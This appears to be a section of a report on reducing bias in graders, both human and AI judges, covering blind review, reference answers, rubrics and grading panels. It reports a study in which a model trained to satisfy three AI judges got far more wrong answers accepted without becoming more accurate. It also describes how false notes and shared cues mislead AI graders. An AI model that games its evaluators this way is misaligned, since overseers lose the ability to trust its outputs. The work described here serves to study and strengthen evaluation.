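A grader sometimes needs information that could also bias the verdict. Forensic scientists have a procedure for this, linear sequential unmasking, proposed in *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and Meissner, 2015). A fingerprint examiner first analyzes the print from the crime scene, without seeing the suspect's, and records a conclusion and a confidence level. The examiner then sees the suspect's print and may revise the first analysis within limits. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* adds that examiners should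 document every change. An expanded version also orders the remaining information. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, experts should start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant.

A firm could apply the procedure to the brief as follows:

1. A coordinator who won't grade the brief removes the model's name, the colleague's remark and any earlier scores.
2. The grader receives the standard, the company's filing and a list of the quantities to check, but not the brief. The grader writes down revenue of $46 million and $40 million and calculates growth of 15%.
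3. The grader opens the brief, finds 12%, and records a fail with the reason and a confidence of, say, 98%. Nobody can edit this entry afterward.
4. The coordinator reveals the remaining context one item at a time, starting with whatever bears most directly on the figures.
5. The grader may change the verdict, but must log which item prompted the change and why.

Suppose the first item is a note that the client wants growth after inflation, which was 2.7%. Dividing 1.15 by 1.027 gives 1.12, so the brief's 12% is correct. The grader should change the verdict to a pass and log the calculation, and the firm should add the definition to the standard so the next grader has it from the start. The next item is the colleague's remark about fifty correct briefs. It has no bearing on the arithmetic, and a grader who changed a fail to a pass because of it would have no convincing reason to log.

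The log also measures distortion. If graders often change fails to passes after learning the model's name but rarely do the reverse, the name is affecting their verdicts. The main drawback is the time this takes the coordinator, though software can do most of the coordinator's work when the judge is an AI.

The evidence for the full procedure is weaker than the evidence for blinding. Dror cites experiments in which the order of information affected people's judgments, and notes that the FBI's laboratory adopted a more linear approach partly because of a false fingerprint identification. Neither the experiments nor the FBI's change shows how many errors the procedure prevents.

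Liu and Gao tested a similar order on deepseek-chat, which reviewed each function without notes and then reconsidered with them. This was the only method that made true notes clearly useful, raising accuracy by 5 points. With false assurances, detection also rose by about 5 points, but that could be chance. Recording a verdict first doesn't stop a grader from abandoning it for a bad reason. A rule requiring graders to justify changes might, but the experiment didn't include one.

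### When context helps

Context often makes graders more accurate. A doctor reads an X-ray more accurately after hearing where the patient feels pain, and a programmer who knows a system's history knows which parts tend to break. Liu and Gao found some support for this. When the notes were true, deleting the assurances lowered deepseek-chat's detection of vulnerable functions by 10 points.

We can answer much of the objection by separating the information a grader needs to apply the standard from information that only suggests a verdict. The first kind includes the filing, the definition of revenue and the client's instructions, and the second includes the model's name, an earlier score and the launch date. Dror draws a similar line between relevant and irrelevant information, but warns that relevant information can also bias people. He would keep relevant information when it is very relevant,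 and might remove it when it is only slightly relevant and strongly biasing.

A known bug history can both guide a grader and bias them. Suppose a grader is reviewing an AI-written change to a billing program, and the last three changes all mishandled refunds. Knowing this helps the grader decide where to look, but it also makes a fail seem likely before the grader has read any code. The firm can give the guidance without the bias by instructing the grader to test a charge with an equal refund and leaving out the three failures. If every grader gets this instruction for every model's changes, the comparison between models also stays fair.

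If graders aren't told the past failure rate, they lose information about how much checking is worthwhile. The firm can use the rate to decide this itself and give graders a fixed amount of time, without giving them a reason to expect a particular verdict.

Some evidence suggests that pointing a grader to a specific place helps even when the pointer is wrong. Liu and Gao also gave deepseek-chat false alarms, which claimed that repaired functions lacked a safety check. The model correctly cleared 79% of these functions, compared with 67% when it had true notes. It often looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. It disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances, even though it could refute both about equally well when asked to check them. The model seems more likely to search after an alarm than after an assurance, which gives it a reason to stop.

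False claims of failure in the earlier experiment with expert notes did more harm than these false alarms did. Those notes gave an expert's conclusion about a whole run, while the alarms were about particular lines of code that the model could inspect.

A general statement that a flaw is present mostly makes a grader more willing to report one. When Alexopoulos and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Haiku that files contained a particular type of vulnerability, the share of vulnerable files it flagged rose from 68% to 83%, but the share of repaired files it wrongly flagged also rose, from 68% to 82%. The model could barely distinguish vulnerable files from repaired ones, with or without the statement. Shahriar and colleagues found the same pattern across eight models. Cues about authors, tasks and earlier results changed how often the models flagged code but didn't improve their ability to detect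 flaws.

### Reference answers

A correct reference answer reduces how much a grader needs to know and how much expectation can influence the verdict. In *Graders Should Cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) gave AI judges reference solutions or guidelines written for each problem. With this help, the judges outperformed individual human raters on one benchmark and came close to expert graders on Olympiad-level mathematics. Weaker models could also grade stronger ones, which matters when no available judge can solve the problem alone. However, someone has to write a correct reference for every task.

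When no reference answer exists, an AI judge can write its own before it sees the output. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that a judge that answered first accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, notes that in the same research, a judge asked to reason step by step with the output in view still accepted 71.9%. Gozel also examined the default settings of eight popular grading tools. None of the 24 relevant settings made the judge answer first, and nine used the step-by-step method.

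To find out when answering first works, Gozel had a model write 96 programs per run for each of four small tasks. After each round of eight, the two highest-scoring programs served as examples for the next round. Half of the score came from visible tests and half from an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests then showed whether the programs were correct. On two tasks, the model wrote correct programs from the start. For the other two tasks, the table shows how many programs in each of two runs scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed the hidden tests.

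| Task | Judge saw the program first | Judge answered first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping ranges of numbers | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading lengths of time from text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

Having the judge answer first eliminated the problem on one task but made it worse on the other, where the judge's own answer was wrong. The judge wrote a program that accepted badly formatted durations it should have rejected, then rewarded other programs for making the same mistake. A human grader could do the same. Someone who divides the $6 million increase by this year's revenue instead of last year's gets 13%, and will then confidently reject a brief that correctly says 15%.

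Gozel suggests asking the judge to solve each task before grading and scoring its answers with the hidden tests. This cost about 15 pence for the larger judge, Opus 4.8, which solved the range task in only one of three attempts, so its perfect grading record on that task probably involved some luck. It never solved the other task. A smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, solved the range task in all three attempts. Even when it saw the programs first, only 4 of the 96 programs in its run got high scores but failed the hidden tests. A developer should therefore test a judge on the specific task and not assume that a larger model will grade it better.

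References from other sources can mislead as well. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Krumdick and colleagues showing that the quality of a reference affects an AI judge's performance. A firm that plans to use one reference for thousands of verdicts should have a second expert check it, because a mistake in it will bias every verdict the same way.

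### Narrow criteria

Graders can also split the standard into narrow criteria and judge the output on each one separately. This might stop a good first impression from raising every score, and it directs attention to parts of the output that a grader might skip. So far, though, the results for AI judges are discouraging.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, compared five grading methods on essays, biology tasks and responses to harmful requests that experts had already graded. Giving the AI judge the whole rubric in a single prompt worked best, with errors 9 to 25 percentage points smaller than those of the baseline AI graders. The baselines included other grading models, so the rubric may not account for the whole difference. Splitting the rubric into separately judged criteria did consistently worse than the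 simpler approaches. A list of required items may help small models, but it had no consistent advantage. The single-rubric judge also did at least as well as a small group of nonexpert people, at less than a thousandth of the cost.

A judge that scores several criteria may not assess each one separately. Feuer and colleagues had four AI judges score answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then give an overall verdict. Most pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.93, so an answer that scored well on style nearly always scored well on correctness. The five scores left between 26% and about 90% of the variation in the overall verdict unexplained. Scoring one criterion at a time changed the scores considerably but didn't change the ranking of the models. The experiment had no correct answers to compare with, so it can't show which set of scores was more accurate.

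A checklist can make a grader miss more flaws. In a small preliminary test, Liu and Gao had deepseek-chat judge 30 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. It judged both functions correctly in 10 pairs without notes and in 11 with them. When the notes were written as a checklist, it got only 5 or 6 pairs right, because it tended to call the code safe once it had worked through the list.

The way a rubric combines its criteria can also hide a serious error. If the brief meets nine of ten equally weighted criteria, it scores 90%, even though the wrong growth rate should make it fail. Easy criteria add to the problem by raising scores. One of Gozel's hidden tests checked for something the task had never required, and every program passed it. Without that test, the programs' average score in one run would have been 52% instead of 68%.

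Narrow criteria are more promising when they specify a check that would expose a particular flaw. In the earlier experiment with Python programs, people who tested a specific requirement usually got a result that revealed the defect. For the brief, "recalculate growth from the filing" is such a criterion, whereas "rate accuracy from 1 to 5" lets the grader skip the calculation.

### Evidence for the verdict

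A firm can also require graders to cite evidence for each verdict, so that they have to look at the evidence and another person can check it. But a grader may cite the right passage and misread it. In Gozel's range task, one program merged the ranges 1–2 and 3–4, which don't touch. The judge quoted the faulty condition, described what it did and gave this as a reason for a perfect score.

A grader can also be right to flag a file as vulnerable but give the wrong reason. When Alexopoulos and colleagues gave six AI models vulnerable files with a neutral prompt, 46% to 71% of the explanations for correct flags pointed to an unrelated problem, depending on the model. Counting only the flags would greatly overestimate how many vulnerabilities the models had found. Requiring graders to give the location of each flaw reveals which correct flags were lucky, though it doesn't make graders better at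 finding flaws.

This suggests that evidence is most useful when someone other than the grader checks it. The evidence checklist described earlier required observations from tool-using judges but left the same judges to interpret them, and it prevented few harmful flips. For the brief, software could compare every cited figure with the filing and repeat every calculation. A person would then need to check only the discrepancies.

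### Outputs that are easier to check

A model can make its output easier to check by supplying sources or tests with it. If each figure in a brief links to the relevant line of the source filing, a grader spends less time searching. In Lijo's model of checking, halving the time needed to find an error roughly halves the number of errors a well-informed grader misses. Lijo predicts that adding sources, tests or a list of changes will reduce both missed errors and total time, but hasn't tested this.

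Attached material can also falsely reassure a grader. Every program in Gozel's range task, including the faulty ones, passed all the visible tests. Those tests checked that the program merged ranges that touch, such as 1–2 and 2–3, but included no case that correct and faulty programs would handle differently, such as 1–2 and 3–4. A grader should ask what kind of mistake a test would catch before counting a pass as evidence. Someone other than the model should also write some of the tests, because a model that misunderstands the task may write tests with the same misunderstanding.

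Links to sources help only if the grader checks the sources. Liu and Gao printed the code beside each note, but the model still didn't use the contradiction between them. A firm could require the grader to copy the figure from the filing before seeing the brief's figure, which would combine an easily checked source with a judgment made in advance.

### Several graders

Averaging several graders' scores reduces noise but can't remove an error they all share. If every grader has the same bias and their individual noise is independent, the typical error of their average score is

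typical error = √(bias² + noise² / number of graders)

Suppose hearing praise for the model raises a grader's score by half a point, and each grader's own random error has a standard deviation of one point. The table compares panels that hear the praise with panels that don't.

| Graders | Typical error with the praise | Typical error without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
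| 25 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.10 |

Averaging the scores of five graders who didn't hear the praise gives a typical error of 0.45. When graders have heard the praise, the typical error stays at 0.5 or above no matter how many scores are averaged. Hiding the praise makes little difference with a single grader, because noise causes most of the error. It matters much more on a benchmark, where averaging over many outputs removes most of the noise but leaves the bias.

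Majority votes have the same limit. If three graders always make the same mistakes, their majority vote is no more accurate than one grader's judgment. The nine AI judges described earlier were worth only about two independent votes.

Training can exploit the errors that a panel's members share. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* describes a model trained to satisfy three AI judges at once. The panel used the lowest of the three scores, so a wrong answer had to convince every judge. The panel accepted 41.2% of the model's wrong answers before training and 73.3% afterward, although the model had become no more accurate. The rate of wrong acceptances also rose from 56% to 85% for a fourth judge that played no part in the training, so adding that judge to the panel would have offered little protection.

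Graders who see each other's verdicts lose even more of their independence. Suppose three reviewers in a row each miss 20% of flaws. If their misses are independent, all three will miss a given flaw 0.8% of the time. If the second and third accept whatever the first one passes, all three will miss it 20% of the time. Dror calls the spread of one person's bias to others a bias cascade and recommends keeping people who work on different parts of a case apart. A firm can let its graders discuss a difficult brief, but only after each has recorded a verdict.

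Using different kinds of graders helps if they make different errors. A panel might include an accountant, an AI judge that can open the filing, and software that repeats the calculations. These will probably share fewer mistakes than three copies of one model, but the firm should confirm this on outputs with known errors. Each extra grader adds to the cost, so it makes sense to remove any shared cue before deciding how many graders are worth paying for.

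### Matching the remedy to the cause

The table lists the best-supported remedy for each problem, along with some alternatives that failed in at least one experiment. Those alternatives may still work on other tasks.

| Cause of the error | Remedy with the best evidence | Remedies that have failed |
|---|---|---|
| The grader knows the source or its reputation | Hide the source | Warning that claims about the source's record are unverified |
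| The grader sees an earlier verdict | Remove the verdict | Telling the judge to disregard earlier scores; an evidence checklist |
| Accompanying text contains false claims | Remove the text, or check each claim in a separate step | Labeling assurances as claims to verify; printing the cited line |
| The grader gains from one verdict | Independent assignment and pay, with random rechecks | A flat fee paid by the side with an interest in the result |
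| The grader skips a necessary check | Require a specific check that would expose the flaw | Rerunning the supplied test; a small bonus for accuracy |
| The grader lacks the necessary knowledge | Provide a correct reference answer | Having a judge answer first when it can't do the task |
| All the graders share an expectation | Remove the shared cue | Adding more graders |
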